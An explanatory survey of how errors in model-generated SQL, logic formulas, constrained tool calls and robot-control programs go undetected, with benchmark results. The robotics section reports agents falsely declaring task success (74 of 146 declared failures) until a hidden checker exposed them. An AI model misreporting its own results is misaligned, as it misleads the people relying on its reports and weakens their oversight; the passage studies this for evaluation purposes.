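Most companies keep their records in databases, and a model usually queries these by writing SQL, a language for retrieving and combining data from tables. Researchers call translating questions into SQL queries *text-to-SQL*. Business databases often contain many related tables, and a query can be wrong in ways that are not obvious from reading it.

Suppose customer 7 has placed one order, for 100 euros, and has two addresses on file. A manager asks how much this customer has spent. The model writes a query that unnecessarily brings in the address table:

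```
SELECT SUM(orders.amount)
FROM orders
JOIN addresses
  ON addresses.customer_id = orders.customer_id
WHERE orders.customer_id = 7
```

`JOIN` pairs each order with every address that has the same customer number. The single order therefore appears twice:

| Customer | Amount | Address |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100 | Home |
| 7 | 100 | Office |

`SUM` adds the amounts and returns 200. The database has done exactly what the query specifies, and 200 is a plausible total, so nothing alerts the manager.

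Testing can miss the error too. Benchmarks commonly run the model's query and a reference query on the same test database and compare the results. If every customer in the test data has only one address, both queries return the right total and the faulty one counts as correct. A test customer with two addresses and an order would expose the error, but someone has to think to add one. A reader can catch the error in the query only if they know that customers can have several addresses.

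The reference queries also contain errors. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) describes an audit that found widespread errors in two popular benchmarks, BIRD and Spider 2.0. Technology companies test their systems on a version of Spider 2.0 called Spider 2.0-Snow, but outsiders can check only part of it because the reference queries are public for just 121 of its 547 questions.

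*MCI-SQL* (2026) reports a 15-day review of BIRD's development set, in which annotators worked separately, checked one another's work and then did a final inspection. They corrected 412 examples. In the largest group of these, the question was clear and only the query was wrong, usually because its logic did not match the question.

*SALUS* (2026) gives examples of what such errors look like:

- A question asks for the account numbers of all clients who meet a condition, but the reference query ends with `LIMIT 1` and returns only one of them.
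- "Average score" could mean one school's score or the average across a district, and the reference query assumes the former.
- A question assumes that exactly one human superhero is 185 cm tall, but the database contains several.
- A hint supplied with a question about Michael Schumacher refers to a different racing driver, Alex Yoong.

To earn the point on the first of these questions, a system must repeat the annotator's mistake instead of returning every matching account. A score on such a benchmark therefore measures agreement with the annotators, including their errors, and small differences between systems may mean little.

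Logic benchmarks also contain errors. Olausson and colleagues found errors in 22 of the 204 FOLIO problems they planned to use. Ni and colleagues removed one of 230 LSAT questions and changed the official answers to eight others.

### Sampling and pruning

The simplest check is to translate the same text several times and see whether the results agree. Taking the majority result removes occasional slips, but if a model usually misreads "only", most of its translations will reverse the rule and the majority result will be wrong. Ni and colleagues tried LINC-style majority voting on the LSAT questions. With GPT-4o, accuracy rose from 38.2% with one translation to 44.6% with 20.

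Their own method discards some translations before the vote. The model first drafts a plan in ordinary language, listing the people or objects involved and how to express each condition, and then writes a program from the plan. Drafting a new plan each time makes the translations more varied. The solver then tests every answer option, and the system keeps a translation only if exactly one option is possible. If none is possible, the formulas contradict one another or the question. If more than one is possible, the translation probably left out a condition.

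With 20 translations per question, this pruning raised GPT-4's accuracy from 45.1% to 78.4%. In a separate analysis of 51 questions that still went wrong, the system had discarded every translation for 19 of them. For another 16, some translations passed the test but none gave the right answer. For the last 16, a right answer passed the test but was outvoted. Wrong translations therefore passed the test in at least 32 of the 51 cases.

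The method works because an exam question has exactly one right option, but most requests carry no such guarantee. The faulty query about customer 7 also returns exactly one answer, so it would pass this test. Checking for contradictions is more widely useful. The reversed rule creates a contradiction only if the club's rules also state that suspended members may not enter. The solver will then detect that the rules imply Dana both may and may not enter. Ye and colleagues likewise let SatLM decline to answer when its formulas were contradictory or allowed several solutions.

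Stronger models have less room to improve on this exam. Kimi-K2.5 scored 95.7% when it reasoned in words and 95.4% with translation and pruning. DeepSeek-R1 still improved, from 83.0% to 93.8%.

### Translating back

Another check is to translate the formula back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original sentence. If the reversed club rule comes back as "All members may enter", even someone who cannot read logic will see the mistake. But the model that translates back may have the same weakness as the one that wrote the formula. If it treats "all" and "only" as interchangeable, it may turn the wrong formula into "Only members may enter", and the comparison will show no difference.

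Some versions translate the English into logic again so that a solver can compare the two formulas. The comparison is precise, but a model still produces both formulas. Asking a model directly whether a formula matches a sentence is simpler, but this also depends on the model's judgement.

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, compared these checks with one that reaches its verdict without a language model. They took correct formulas and made one change to each, such as reversing an arrow, removing a condition or swapping "all" and "some". A good check should accept the original and reject the altered version. The researchers took fairly simple sentences from ProofWriter and made LongFaithCheck to provide longer ones.

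| Check | ProofWriter: correct accepted | ProofWriter: wrong rejected | LongFaithCheck: correct accepted | LongFaithCheck: wrong rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a model (Qwen) | 80.1% | 97.8% | 98.8% | 49.9% |
| Translating back and again into logic | 90.3% | 22.0% | 0.9% | 98.8% |
| FOL-Proof | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Of the first two checks, the model acting as judge accepted about half of the wrong formulas on the longer sentences, while the check that translated formulas back rejected almost every formula, right or wrong. The models were small (the Qwen model had 7 billion parameters), and frontier models would probably do better.

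### An independent reading of the sentence

FOL-Proof obtains its second opinion from the English Resource Grammar, a large set of rules about English that linguists wrote by hand. The check has four steps:

1. The grammar analyses the original sentence, without using the model's formula, and produces every structure that its rules allow.
2. Fixed rules turn each structure into a logical formula. "Every student saw a teacher" yields two, one in which all the students saw the same teacher and one in which they may have seen different teachers.
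3. For each of these formulas ψ and the model's formula φ, Z3 looks for a situation in which ¬(φ ↔ ψ) is true, meaning that one formula holds and the other does not.
4. If no such situation exists for some ψ, the two are equivalent and FOL-Proof certifies the translation. If every ψ differs from φ, it rejects the translation. If the grammar or the solver cannot settle the matter, it gives no verdict.

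A situation with one member who may not enter is enough to distinguish the two formulas for the club's rule. In that situation, "anyone who may enter is a member" is true, but "every member may enter" is false.

Comparing a translation with several readings of a sentence avoids penalising a model for choosing a legitimate meaning that a benchmark's annotator did not intend, but it also causes the errors that remain. When Clark and Katz tested translations produced by language models, FOL-Proof's verdicts matched the reference for at least 99.7% of translations on each of four benchmarks. On two of the benchmarks, every disagreement was a case where FOL-Proof accepted a translation that the reference marked as wrong. Some of these involved sentences of the form "Some guest is not a member". FOL-Proof certified the reading "No guest is a member" because the grammar allows it, although few people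 would mean that.

The main drawback is that many problems go unanswered. FOL-Proof gave no verdict on 22% of ProofWriter's correct translations, because the grammar analysis was incomplete or contained a construction that the conversion rules did not cover. When a system answered only if FOL-Proof had certified every sentence in a problem, all its answers on three benchmarks were correct, but it answered only 25.5% of the questions in ProofWriter, 56.7% in PrOntoQA and 70.2% in RuleTaker.

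These benchmarks also use much more regular language than contracts do. FOL-Proof matches the names in the two formulas by spelling and word form, so it does not recognise synonyms. Each new field also needs its own conversion rules. Clark and Katz used a language model to help write those rules, then tested and froze them. Mistakes in the rules could lead to wrong certificates even though no model is used in the final comparison.

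The check can also guide corrections. In 500 cases where FOL-Proof had rejected a translation, telling the model to try again led to a certified formula 4.8% of the time. A short diagnosis of the error raised the rate to 22.8%. Showing the model the grammar's own formulas raised it to 62.6%, but this left the model little to translate.

FOL-Proof also checks each sentence separately, so it can confirm only that a formula matches that sentence's meaning. Even if it certified both sentences about Harry and *Walden*, the prover still could not conclude that Harry gained knowledge, because neither sentence states that Harry is a person.

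## Grammar-constrained output and tool calls: guaranteed form without guaranteed meaning

Most of GPT-4's translations of the LSAT questions failed to run in the solver, even after repair. Some failures of this kind are errors of form, such as a missing bracket. *Constrained decoding* prevents these errors. At each step of generation, it blocks every token that would break a given grammar.

A grammar is a set of rules for which texts are legal. A grammar for the bakery's expressions might allow whole numbers joined by the four arithmetic operators. It would rule out `12*24-`, which ends too early, but allow both `12*24-37` and `12*24+37`.

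### How the blocking works

Constrained decoding wraps the model in a loop of ordinary code:

1. A parser reads the text so far and keeps track of its position in the grammar.
2. The parser lists every token that could come next in a legal text.
3. The code sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, a step called masking.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, then samples a token.
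5. The loop repeats until the text is complete.

Let p(t | x) be the probability that the model gives to token t after the text x, and let A(x) be the set of legal next tokens. The new probability of a legal token is

q(t | x) = p(t | x) / Σ p(s | x), where the sum runs over every s in A(x)

and the new probability of any other token is 0. Suppose that after `12*` the model gives 60% to `24`, 15% to `37` and 25% to the word "trays". Masking removes "trays", and dividing the other two by 0.75 gives 80% and 20%.

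The model needs no retraining. According to *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), the method works with any model that writes token by token, as long as the code can access the probabilities. The model's tokens don't line up with the grammar's symbols, which complicates the method. The characters `({`, for example, may form a single token that finishes one part of a program and starts the next. Testing the whole vocabulary against the grammar at every step can also be slow. The method in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) works out in advance what each token requires of the parser, so generation runs at close to its normal speed.

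The guarantee covers only finished texts. If a model reaches its length limit halfway through, the closing brackets will be missing.

### Legal texts with the wrong probabilities

Masking also changes the relative probabilities of the legal texts. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with binary strings of length five. Its imaginary model picks 0 or 1 with equal probability at every step, so each of the 32 strings has probability 1/32. The grammar's only rule is that a string that starts with 0 must continue with 0s. This leaves 17 legal strings, 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. The model gives them equal probability, so each should have probability 1/17.

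At the first step both digits are legal, so masking changes nothing and the model picks 0 half the time. After that 0, the mask blocks every 1, so the string must be 00000. That string therefore has probability 1/2, and the 16 strings that start with 1 share the other half.

| String | Without a constraint | Correct under the rule | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| Each string starting with 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/32 |
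| Each other string starting with 0 | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

This happens because the mask depends only on whether a token can lead to a legal text, not on how likely the model is to write one after that token.

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from real code in which a programmer using PyTorch 2.0 wants the rank of a matrix. The model assigns a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, which this version no longer has, 19.21% to its replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and only 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which does something else. With masking, the model usually still begins with `matrix`, because that is a legal start to `matrix_power`. The mask then blocks `rank`, which raises the probability of `matrix_power` to 57.70%. Masking therefore changes the most likely result from a call to a missing function, which would have caused an error message, to the name of a real function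 that does the wrong job.

### Correcting the probabilities

The exact correction multiplies each legal token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing without the constraint after that token, would produce a legal text. In the binary example, that chance is 1/16 after a first 0 and 1 after a first 1. The products are 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32 and 1/2 × 1 = 16/32. Rescaled to sum to 1, they become 1/17 and 16/17, which are the correct probabilities.

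For a real model this calculation usually takes too much computation, because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with length and each new token can depend on all the text before it. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that the calculation is hard even for a rule as simple as "end at exactly this length". The proof uses a model that assigns true or false at random to the m variables of a logical formula, then stops at once only if the assignment makes the formula true. The probability that it stops there is the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ. An efficient way to calculate this probability for every such model would therefore also be an efficient way to count the solutions of any formula, and nobody knows one.

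The distortion can be corrected when the grammar is small. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, studied small formats in JSON, a notation that puts named fields in braces. They could list every legal text, and the exact correction removed the distortion. Before correction, the masked and correct distributions for formats with only 3 to 24 legal texts were between 0.17 and 0.68 apart on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

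For larger grammars there are several alternatives:

- *Rejection sampling*, as *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes it, lets the model write freely and discards illegal texts. The probabilities come out right, but the wait can be very long. In one test with balanced brackets, Nie and colleagues put the chance that Qwen3-8B would write a legal string at about one in ten million.
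- *Learning from failures* is the approach of ASAp, the method introduced in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024). It lowers the probability of beginnings that led to illegal texts in earlier samples, and so moves gradually towards the correct distribution.
- *Backtracking* is how AdapTrack handles the matrix example. Once the mask blocks `rank`, the method recalculates the probability of starting with `matrix` as 0.55% instead of 60.46%, so it nearly always goes back and picks another beginning.
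- *Prediction* replaces the exact chance of a legal ending with an estimate. Özgü and colleagues trained a small model for each grammar on 1,000 freely written texts. Its full version reduced the average distortion to between a quarter and a fifth of masking's and took at most 1.25 times as long. ASAp took up to 20 times as long as masking.
- *Training* adapts the language model to the grammar beforehand. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, illustrate the need for this with a model that wants to write "great" or "huge", neither of which is legal. It settles for "real" and continues with "disaster", when the right output was "major success". On three tasks, their training improved scores by an average of 9.8 points over ordinary masking.

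Most of these methods are meant to restore the relative probabilities that the model assigns to the legal texts. If the model gives `12*24+37` a higher probability than the other legal texts, even the exact correction will leave it the most probable.

### Whether constraints harm reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reason worse when they have to answer in a fixed format. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 76.0% in ordinary text and 49.3% when the prompt prescribed JSON with particular fields. That drop came from the instructions alone, without a mask. In "JSON mode", which forces valid JSON, GPT-3.5 put the answer field before the reasoning field every time on one task, so it answered before reasoning. On classification tasks, where the model only has to pick a label, JSON mode was competitive with the alternatives and sometimes better.

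These comparisons changed the prompt, the format and sometimes the order of the reasoning all at once. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of the mask from the effect of asking for a format by giving six open models the same prompt with the mask on and off. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format without a mask.

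One of those three, gpt-5.4-nano, was 59 points less accurate on competition mathematics when a mask enforced XML, another format with labelled fields, than in free text. It wrote phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in the answer field instead of a result, and the grammar allowed this.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that masking an answer cannot lower the chance that it is correct, under three conditions. The prompt and the expected format must stay the same, the reasoning before the answer must stay the same, and the grammar must allow the correct answer. Let Y be the correct answer, and let Z₁ to Z_T be the total probability that the model gives to legal tokens at each step on the way to Y. Then

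P_masked(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

Each Z is at most 1, so the result is never smaller than P(Y).

This is compatible with the distortion described above, because the two results use different baselines. In the table of binary strings, masking lowers no legal string below its original probability of 1/32, but it leaves 16 of them below the correct 1/17. Similarly, masking raised the probability of `linalg.matrix_rank` from 19.21% to 20.12%, but removing `matrix_rank` and rescaling everything else would have raised it to at least 45%.

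Nguyen and colleagues also report gains in experiments with open models, though some of these reflect the scoring, which counts an answer as wrong if software cannot parse it. Gemma2-9B scored 0% on word problems in JSON without a mask and 86.7% with one, but only 0.2% of its unmasked replies could be parsed. The most consistent gains came from grammars that included knowledge about the answer. When asked to join the last letters of four names, Llama3-8B scored 53.6% with a grammar that enforced only JSON and 71.0% with one that also required exactly four letters. In one case, a model had correctly found the letters o, y, a and a but wrote "oya", and the stricter grammar changed this to "oyaa".

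The 2024 losses and the 2026 proof therefore do not conflict, because Tam and colleagues tested models that had to reason inside a format, while the proof assumes the reasoning is already fixed. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that if the mask also applies to the reasoning, it could help or hurt.

The practical advice is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the final output. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) had a model write an unconstrained draft, then produce the structured answer with the draft in its context. A one-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K rose from 15.2% to 39.0%. They suggest that the draft makes the legal tokens more probable, so the mask has less to change.

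The complexity of the format also matters. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost no accuracy on competition mathematics with Lee and colleagues' two-field format. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, asked it to fill in a much longer template on a similar test, and its accuracy fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because its replies reached the length limit. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without the template.

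### From schema to payment

Tool calls depend heavily on fixed formats, because other software has to read them. For each function that a model may call, a developer writes a *schema*, a machine-readable list of the arguments with their types and permitted values. The schema for a function called `pay` might require an account number of two letters and eight digits, an amount between 0.01 and 10,000, and a currency from a short list. A typical call then goes through these steps:

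1. The harness puts the function's name, description and schema into the prompt, along with the user's request.
2. The model writes a call, such as `{"tool": "pay", "account": "NL20264471", "amount": 250, "currency": "EUR"}`. A mask built from the schema can enforce its form.
3. Ordinary code validates the call by checking that every required field is there and that each value has the right type and range.
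4. If the call passes, the harness runs the payment function.
5. The harness adds the function's result to the prompt, and the model continues.

Suppose the user wanted to pay a plumber whose account number is NL20264417, but the model swapped the last two digits and wrote NL20264471, which belongs to a stranger. The call passes validation because the number has two letters and eight digits, and the stranger receives 250 euros.

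Better checks would catch some such errors. Many real account numbers contain check digits that reveal swapped digits, but not a genuine number copied from the wrong invoice. A list of approved payees would block a payment to the stranger, but not one sent to the electrician instead of the plumber. Other rules can limit which calls run and in what order. But the validator doesn't read the prose request, which is the only place the user's intention appears.

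A strict schema can cause errors. If the user never gave an account number, a mask that requires one will block words such as "unknown", and the model has to produce ten characters that look like an account number. The grammar has excluded the right response, so the proof by Nguyen and colleagues does not apply. Designers can avoid this by permitting an empty value or letting the model ask a question instead of making a call.

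Forcing a model to call a function can also stop it from reasoning before it answers. When Fan made GPT-4o-mini submit its answers to 100 hard mathematics problems through a function call, the model wrote only the arguments, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. When the call was optional, the model made one for only 8 of the problems and scored 57%.

### One program, many calls

In 2025 and 2026, developers increasingly let models write short programs that combine many calls, instead of making one structured call at a time. In *Recursive Language Models*, for example, a loop in such a program can call another model hundreds of times.

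Suppose a shop wants to refund every customer whom it charged twice in March. With single calls, the model would fetch the list of charges, read it, and write a separate refund call for each duplicate, copying the charge number every time. It could instead write this program:

```
seen = set()
for charge in list_charges("2026-03"):
    key = (charge.customer, charge.amount)
    if key in seen:
        refund(charge.id)
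    seen.add(key)
```

The charge number now passes directly from one function to the other, so the model cannot miscopy it. The model also doesn't have to read thousands of charges, and *E-Bench* found code most helpful for this kind of task.

A program makes the rule behind the refunds easier to review, but the individual refunds harder. Forty separate refund calls would give a reviewer forty charge numbers but no rule connecting them. The program states the rule in six lines, and a careful reader may notice that it is wrong, because someone who bought the same €4 coffee on two different days would get a refund too. But the program doesn't show which charges it will select, and its single call to `refund` may run 40 times or 4,000, depending on the data. The harness can still validate each call as it runs, but the coffee refunds will pass because their charge numbers are real.

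A trial run can give the reviewer both kinds of information. The developer replaces `refund` with a function that only records each request, and the reviewer checks the list of requests together with the program before any money moves. A trial run is less reliable when later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. A program that issues a refund and then acts on the customer's new balance may follow different steps when the refund is only simulated.

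### Types and scopes

A schema may treat customer numbers and charge numbers alike, because both are strings of digits. In a programming language with strict types, a developer can give them different types, so that `refund(charge.customer)` is an error. Scoping rules, which determine where in a program each variable exists, would catch a call that uses `charge` before the program defines it.

An ordinary grammar cannot enforce such rules in general, because whether a name is legal depends on what the program has already defined. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, built a parser that records the variables in scope and their types, and uses this record to fill in the grammar as the program grows. Where the next value must be text, for instance, the parser allows only variables and functions that can yield text.

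The researchers used this parser to generate video game scripts in a strictly typed version of the language Lua. The scripts could call only the functions that the game provided. Further restrictions on the language and careful design of those functions also guarantee that a script will finish running without an error. A game that adds new scripts during play needs this guarantee because no programmer is there to fix a crash.

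Applied to the shop and its payments, constraints of increasing strength would have these effects:

| Constraint | A mistake it blocks | A mistake it allows |
|---|---|---|
| JSON grammar | A missing brace | An amount written as "two hundred" |
| Schema | An amount written as "two hundred" | A customer number in place of a charge number |
| Types and scopes | A customer number in place of a charge number | A loop that never ends |
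| Guarantee of finishing without errors | A loop that never ends | A refund for the second coffee |

Each constraint comes closer to what the user means only because someone has written more of that meaning into rules. The four-letter grammar helped Llama3-8B because the grammar's designers knew how long the answer had to be. A bank could create a type for approved payees and let only its own look-up function produce values of that type. A program that obeyed the type rules could not then pay an account number that the model had made up or miscopied, but it could still pay the wrong approved payee, such as the electrician instead of the plumber.

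## Programs as robot policies

When the shop's program calls `refund`, the payment system either issues the refund or returns an error. Robots are less dependable. A robot can complete a call to `pick_up("mug")`, moving every motor as instructed, and still leave the mug on the table.

In robotics, a *policy* is a rule that determines a robot's next action from what its sensors detect. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a language model write policies as Python programs.

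### From a command to a moving arm

The prompt for the language model, Codex, began with the names of functions it could call, followed by a few example commands, each written as a comment above the code that carries it out. The new command came last, as another comment, and Codex wrote the code to follow it. The functions included perception primitives, such as one that returns the position of a named object, and control primitives, such as one that puts one object on top of another. As in ViperGPT, trained detectors handled perception, so reading the program did not show how that part worked.

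Codex also had to choose numbers. One example moved a bowl "toward the left" by 0.3 metres. For a new command to move a block "a bit to the right", Codex wrote 0.1, although nobody had defined "a bit".

Another command was to stack the blocks in the empty bowl. Suppose the table holds a red block, a green block and an empty blue bowl. With the names shortened, Codex's program is:

```
bowl = parse_obj("empty bowl")
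blocks = parse_obj("blocks")
stack_in_order([bowl] + blocks)
```

The command then becomes motion in five steps:

1. Ordinary code checks the program's text. It rejects any program that imports other software, uses Python's special double-underscore names, or calls `exec` or `eval`, which would run further text as code.
2. The function `stack_in_order` does not exist yet. The system discovers this by comparing the functions that the program calls with those it has, and prompts Codex to write the missing one. If the new function calls another missing function, the system prompts Codex again, and so on until nothing is missing.
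3. Python starts the program. Each call to `parse_obj` prompts Codex once more, this time to select the objects that match a phrase. The combined list is blue bowl, red block, green block.
4. The new function goes through the list in order. It calls the primitive `put_first_on_second` to put the red block on the blue bowl, then calls it again to put the green block on the red one.
5. For each call, the primitive looks up both positions. The arm moves a suction gripper above the block, lowers it until it touches something and turns on the suction. It then carries the block to its destination, lowers it and lets go.

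The function from step 2 is only three lines long:

```
def stack_in_order(names):
    for i in range(len(names) - 1):
        put_first_on_second(names[i + 1], names[i])
```

The order of the list determines the order of the stack, so reversing the colours would mean changing the list but not the loop.

Liang and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with ten blocks and ten bowls, running each task 50 times. They compared it with CLIPort, a network trained on 30,000 demonstrations. On familiar multi-step commands, the programs succeeded 97.2% of the time and CLIPort 78.8%. CLIPort did better on familiar commands that depended on exact positions, succeeding 97.3% of the time against 89.3% for the programs. When the commands and the objects were both new, the programs still succeeded on 80.0% of multi-step tasks and 62.0% of position tasks, while CLIPort almost always failed.

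The researchers published demonstrations on real robots but did not report success rates for them. They attributed many failures on these robots to the detectors, one of which found blocks more reliably when the program used the word "square". They also acknowledged that they could not tell in advance whether a program would be correct.

### Policies without a program

A *vision-language-action model* is a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, with no program in between. Developers train it on recordings of robots at work. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenVLA was trained on 970,000 such recordings.

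When asked to stack the blocks, such a model produces a stream of small changes to the position of the arm and gripper. An operator can still cap the arm's speed or cut its power. But if the robot reaches for the wrong bowl, no line of code specifies which bowl to reach for, and the usual remedy is to collect more demonstrations and retrain the model.

These models are good at tasks that involve a lot of contact. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of folding shirts, where the robot has to keep responding as the cloth moves. The paper found that programs were still brittle at pouring or at inserting one part into another.

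### How much the designers contributed

In the stacking example, `put_first_on_second` does most of the robotics, and Codex did not write it. Fu and colleagues therefore asked how well language models control robots when designers give them less help. They tested 12 models on seven simulated tasks, including lifting a cube, wiping up a spill and passing an object from one arm to the other. Each task had 100 trials per setting. In four of the settings, the model wrote one program and had no chance to correct it:

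| Source of object positions | Functions available | Examples of their use |
|---|---|---|
| Exact data from the simulator | High-level | No |
| Cameras and trained vision models | High-level | No |
| Cameras and trained vision models | Low-level | Yes |
| Cameras and trained vision models | Low-level | No |

With high-level functions, a program that lifts a cube can call functions to get a suitable grip, move the gripper there, close it and raise it. With low-level functions, the program has to take a picture, get the cube's outline from one network and possible grips from another, and convert the grips from the camera's coordinates to the room's. It then has to choose a grip and calculate the angle of every joint in the arm.

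Average success fell with each row of the table. The first drop reflects errors in perception, and the last reflects the loss of the examples. Only the drop between the second and third rows bears on the designers' contribution, and it occurred even though the low-level functions came with examples. More programs crashed with low-level functions, but this explained only part of the drop.

For comparison, seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years' experience programming robots, wrote their own programs with the same functions. Their programs succeeded 88.5% of the time on average. No model matched this rate in the last setting, but the experts had an advantage because they could run and debug their programs before the test.

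Models recovered much of the loss when they could try again. In further settings, they received the program's printed output and error messages, then wrote more code. Nobody reset the scene, so a dropped cube stayed where it fell. This feedback helped most models, but adding camera pictures made the results worse than text alone. Results were best when a second model described in words what had changed and whether the task looked complete. With these descriptions, Gemini 3 Pro did better with low-level functions than it had with high-level functions and a single attempt, and about as well as it did with high-level functions and the same feedback.

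Fu and colleagues then built an agent that also had nine helper functions, collected from earlier successful programs, and combined several draft programs at each turn. It matched or beat the experts' code on four of the seven tasks, although the experts' programs had to succeed in one run. Feedback can therefore make up for the lack of many of the designers' functions, but models then write more of the code and another model helps judge the result.

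### Finished motions and unfinished tasks

*CodeActionBench*, published in September 2026, gave its agents even less help. They had ordinary colour pictures but no depth sensor, object detector or grasp planner. To locate a mug, an agent could mark the same point on it in two pictures taken from different positions, and a function would calculate where that point was. Conventional software still worked out how to move the joints.

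The benchmark has 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Nine combinations of model and harness made three attempts at each task, 675 in all, and 27.3% of the attempts succeeded. Success ranged from 2.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 73.3% for GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's Codex CLI, which solved 22 of the 25 tasks at least once. Each task began from the same scene every time, so the benchmark did not test how the agents would cope if someone moved the objects. The agents were slow. The median attempt by the fastest, GPT-6 Astra, took about eight minutes for 33 seconds of simulated movement.

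After each command, the agent learned whether the arm had reached the position it was sent to. GPT-6 Astra completed about 85% of its movements, but a task can fail even when every movement is completed. For example, if a mug slips out of the gripper on the way to its rack, the arm can still finish the remaining movements and open an empty gripper at the rack. Lyu and colleagues found completed movements in failed attempts, but they did not count how many failed attempts had every movement completed.

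They did record how far each of the 491 failed attempts got. In 280, they could not confirm that the gripper had reached the right area. In 77, they could not confirm that it had control of the object. In another 122, the robot reached the place where it had to act but either did not achieve the required result or achieved it and then lost it. The other 12 failed only on the final state of the gripper or were unclear. Among the three most successful combinations, problems with controlling the object or achieving the result accounted for 57 of 99 failures. When a stronger agent fails, it is therefore more likely to have already reached the right place, so a record of the arm's positions alone may look fine.

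The agents were also unreliable judges of their own success. A hidden checker determined the outcome of each attempt, and an agent could end the attempt by declaring success or failure. Most failed attempts ended without a declaration, usually because the agent ran out of calls or time. Another 146 failed attempts ended with a declaration, and in 74 of them the agent wrongly declared success. GPT-6 Astra did so in 3 of its 20 failures, and Claude Opus 5, with the benchmark's own harness, in 13 of 38. Of the 37 declarations by Gemini 3.6 Flash, 19 were false claims of success.

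The checker could expose these claims because it read the exact positions of the objects from the simulator. In a real kitchen, someone would have to look, or install sensors that don't depend on the agent's judgement.

### Comparisons with learned policies

Fu and colleagues tested their full agent against three vision-language-action models on 30 tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark by other researchers that changes the instructions, object positions and other features of an older set of tasks. When the instruction named a different object, the agent succeeded 14% to 18% of the time across three groups of tasks, while the best of the three models, π0.5, never exceeded 1%. When objects swapped places, π0.5 did better in two of the three groups, with success rates of 17% to 38% against the agent's 12% to 26%. The programs were thus better at following a new instruction, but neither approach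 was reliable.

*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger results from a system called URAI. One agent writes tools, such as a complete pick-and-place routine. A second agent looks at the scene, calls a tool, and checks the result before choosing the next call. On five tasks from a benchmark called RoboDojo, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 60.0% of 25 attempts. The public leaderboard listed 58.1% for the best learned policy and 18.7% for π0.5.

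This is rough parity at most, because the test conditions differed and there were only five attempts per task. The average also depends heavily on a block-swapping task for which URAI had a specially suited tool. Without that task, the best learned policy led 63.0% to 55.0%. It scored 80% on folding clothes, while no agent using URAI scored more than 40%.

Language models had their clearest advantage in handling new layouts. According to leaderboard figures that Ge and colleagues cite, learned policies typically kept only 12% to 16% of their success when the objects were rearranged. GPT-6 Astra, using a different set of tools, kept 87%.

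### Readable programs and capable ones

A program made of high-level functions is easy to check. Fu and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to stack a red cube on a green one. Its program looked up both cubes, moved the gripper above the green one and opened the gripper. Anyone reading it can see that the robot never picks up the red cube. Reinforcement learning corrected this mistake, and success on a real robot rose from 3 to 19 out of 25 attempts.

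High-level functions also make it easier to restrict a robot. If a program can move the arm only by calling `put_first_on_second`, and that function works properly, the program can't throw a block, but it also can't pour water or press a button. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that their programs could do only what the control functions allowed and respond only to what the perception functions could describe. For instance, no vision-language model at the time could tell whether a path was "bumpy".

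Low-level code raises this limit. In one example in *CaP-X*, a network proposed and scored grips for an object on a table without taking the table into account. The agent wrote code that selected a grip from above even when one from the side scored higher, and used the highest-scoring grip if none was steep enough. In another example, a program written to find a brown spill tried one vision model, then another with the words "stain" and "brown liquid". A fixed high-level function would have allowed either strategy only if its designers had thought of it.

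The code that chose the grip is much harder to review than the stacking program. It is about 40 lines long, and many of those lines convert between coordinate systems. A comment beside the main test describes a downward tilt of at least 60 degrees, but the test accepts any approach steeper than 30 degrees below the horizontal. The program also prints that it is evaluating the top 10 candidates, then goes through as many as 20. Neither discrepancy necessarily affected the robot, but a reader who relied on the comments would have misunderstood the program, and checking the test itself takes some trigonometry.

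Modularity makes such code easier to review. URAI's pick-and-place routine is a named tool, so a reviewer can study it once instead of in every program. But the tool's code can change while the way other agents call it stays the same. This happened when the agent that writes the tools, guided by one of the researchers, revised the routine seven times to make it fold clothes.

Even a sound tool leaves important choices to the model that calls it. With the final version of the tool, the agents folded the clothes in 3 of 20 attempts. A person who used the same tool and chose the gripping points succeeded in 4 of 5. The agents mainly struggled to choose where to pinch the cloth, and a reviewer could not have predicted those choices by reading the tool's code.

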